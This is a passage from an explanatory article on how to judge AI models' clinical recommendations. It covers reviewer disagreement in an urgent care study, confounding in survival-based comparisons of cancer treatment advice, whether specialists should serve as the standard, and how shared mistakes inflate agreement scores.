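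The reviewers were experienced family, internal and emergency physicians, with much the same training as the doctors they were judging. That seems right for coughs and urinary infections, but it means the study doesn't compare the AI with specialists in the usual sense, such as urologists. The reviewers also often differed from each other. In 114 of the 199 disagreements, the first two were so far apart in rating the AI, the doctor or both that a third had to join them. The published kappa of 0.76 measures agreement between the reviewers' final scores, after those discussions, so their independent judgments must have agreed less.

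Much of the AI's lead came from visits for urinary symptoms, where reviewers rated the AI better in 41 percent of cases and the physician better in 9 percent. In the remaining visits, they rated the AI better in about 16 percent and the physician better in about 12 percent. A reminder to order urine tests might therefore have achieved much of the same benefit.

### Why survival doesn't settle it

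*Comparative Survival Analysis of ChatGPT o1, ChatGPT-4o, and Tumor Board Treatment Recommendations* (Schmidl, Hoch and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 1,757 patients with head and neck cancer to test whether survival could show whose recommendations were right. It compared survival in three groups, based on the recommendations of the tumor board and two older models, o1 and GPT-4o. Patients in o1's group lived significantly longer, but that group also contained more patients with early-stage cancer, who live longer under almost any plan. After the researchers adjusted for stage, smoking and other factors, survival no longer differed significantly between the three groups.

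Doctors had already treated these patients when the models read their records, so the patients' survival reflects how ill they were and the care they received.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, split patients more simply, by whether the treatment they had received matched a model's advice. GPT-4o's advice matched the actual treatment for 31 percent of the 13,614 Koreans with liver cancer in the study. The death rate in the matched group was 26 percent lower among patients with early-stage cancer but 65 percent higher among those with advanced cancer. These figures alone don't show that doctors should follow GPT-4o's advice for early cancers and go against it for advanced ones.

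However, the matched and unmatched patients differed from the start. For early cancers, GPT-4o often recommended removing the tumor, which doctors tended to avoid when the patient's liver was weak, so the matched patients had healthier livers. For advanced cancers, doctors tended to depart from GPT-4o's advice when the liver still worked well and the cancer had spread less. The cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62 percent of the matched patients and 24 percent of the others.

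An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 80 percent of strong patients and 40 percent of frail ones survive for five years, whether they have surgery or a gentler treatment. A model recommends surgery for 100 strong and 100 frail patients. Doctors operate on 90 of the strong patients and 10 of the frail ones, and give the rest the gentler treatment.

| | Strong patients | Frail patients | Five-year survival |
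|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment matched the model's advice | 90 | 10 | 76% |
| Treatment differed from it | 10 | 90 | 44% |

Patients whose doctors "followed" the model do far better, although the choice of treatment made no difference to anyone.

Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences between patients. In the Korean study, adjustment moved the ratio of death rates between matched and unmatched patients from 0.63 to 0.74 for early cancers and from 2.27 to 1.65 for advanced ones. Both ratios moved closer to 1, which would mean no difference, so the recorded differences explain part of the result. The registry didn't include where in the liver the tumor was or whether surgeons could safely reach it, and these may explain much of the rest. Yang and colleagues say that their results can't establish cause and effect. A trial could do so by selecting patients for whom the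 model's recommendation differs from the doctors', confirming that both treatments are acceptable, and assigning one at random.

Doctors' choices depended most on the stage of the cancer, then on platelet count and blood clotting, which both reflect how well the liver works. The models' choices depended more on the size and number of tumors and on whether they had grown into a major vein. The models had the liver results, so missing information can't fully explain the disagreements over early cancers. For advanced cancers, the doctors and models seem to have followed different rules. The researchers had told the models to use American and European guidelines, which recommend drugs that act throughout the body. Korean doctors often treated the tumor directly instead, by injecting chemotherapy into the artery that feeds it and then blocking the artery. GPT-4o had recommended the drug sorafenib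 for 511 patients with advanced cancer who had this treatment.

### Should the specialist be the standard?

Many researchers treat the specialist's decision as correct and every departure from it as a risk to the patient. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* calls the boards the "gold standard" of cancer care. The best evidence for this view comes from studies in which someone else checked the disagreements. In the brain tumor study by Tini and colleagues, an outside specialist agreed with the board more often than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 tended to recommend too much treatment. In Bangkok, the blinded panel rejected Watson's treatment more often than the doctors'.

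The review also argues for caution on practical grounds, because a model states wrong answers as confidently as right ones. A doctor can't tell from the wording whether an unexpected recommendation is an insight or a mistake.

Other researchers object that an agreement score penalizes a model for being right when the specialist is wrong. Jo and colleagues point out that a board's decision isn't necessarily the only correct answer, and that a disagreement may reflect a hospital's habits or details missing from the summary. The urgent care study is the best evidence for the objection. Measured against the physicians' decisions, the AI would have scored 57 percent and the physicians, by definition, 100 percent, but reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal more often than the physicians'. In cancer care, the Bangkok panel sometimes rejected only the doctors' treatment, and in *Augmenting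 Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a model's output led the board to add an examination the board had missed.

Defenders of the specialist standard can reply that urgent care is an easy place for software to do well. The complaints are common, the guidelines are clear and physicians are often in a hurry. A tumor board has several specialists and more time, and it often meets because the guideline doesn't settle the case. The reviewers in the urgent care study had weaknesses too, so their ratings may also be an imperfect standard.

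The objection seems right when the goal is to measure how good a model is, because a standard that treats the specialist as always correct can't detect the specialist's mistakes. The weaknesses of the urgent care study are a reason to use blinded reviewers with no stake in the result, as the MYCIN researchers did in 1979, rather than to go back to counting how often the model and the specialist match.

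The cautious view is stronger in a clinic, because no panel is available to decide which recommendation is right. But a cautious doctor only needs to look at the case again. If doctors assume the model is wrong whenever it disagrees with them, they can't use it to find anything they have missed.

### Mistakes that both sides make

Agreement can mislead too. Suppose a model and a specialist make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions, and each gets 10 wrong. They agree on 80 decisions if they share no mistakes and on all 100 if they make the same 10 mistakes, although each is 90% accurate in both cases.

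| | Mistakes unrelated | Eight mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 88 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 8 |
| Agreement | 82% | 96% |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

The model is right 90 percent of the time in both columns. When it shares more of the specialist's mistakes, its agreement score is much higher, but a doctor who trusts a recommendation because the two agree will be wrong roughly seven times as often.

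The urgent care study offers some evidence that the AI and the physicians tended to fail in the same visits, because Zeltzer and colleagues also reviewed a sample of the visits in which the two agreed. Reviewers rated the physicians' decisions inadequate or harmful in 21 percent of visits and the AI's in 14 percent. If these failures had been unrelated, both would have failed in about 3 percent of visits, but the published figures imply that both failed in more than 5 percent. The AI's advice was potentially harmful in 13 visits, and in roughly eight of those the physician's decision was too. These counts are estimates based on a small sample, and the AI and the physician didn't necessarily make the same mistake each time. Still, only comparing the AI with the physicians would have missed some of its potentially harmful advice.

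A model and a specialist may both be wrong about the same cases because they rely on the same outdated guideline or find the same cases hard. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, GPT-5.4 and the board departed from the guideline, rightly or wrongly, for some of the same patients, which may also be because those cases were difficult.

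The specialist may also have copied the model. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study of 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84 percent of the time. Because the clinicians could see the list, the review treats the figure as a measure of agreement, not accuracy. The urgent care physicians could also see the AI's advice by scrolling down, but nobody recorded how often they did. If a physician followed bad advice, the visit would have counted as an agreement.

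A match on the main treatment can also hide mistakes in the rest of the plan, including omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. In Hamburg, GPT-4 made additional recommendations in 28 of the 33 cases where it agreed with the board on the overall strategy. Experts judged these additions relevant and accurate in 20 cases, partly relevant in five and irrelevant in three.

Researchers who review only the disagreements will miss any errors among the agreements. The obvious remedy is to review a random sample of agreements too, but the sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers checked 85 agreements, as in the urgent care study, and found no errors, the true error rate among agreements could still be as high as 3.5 percent.
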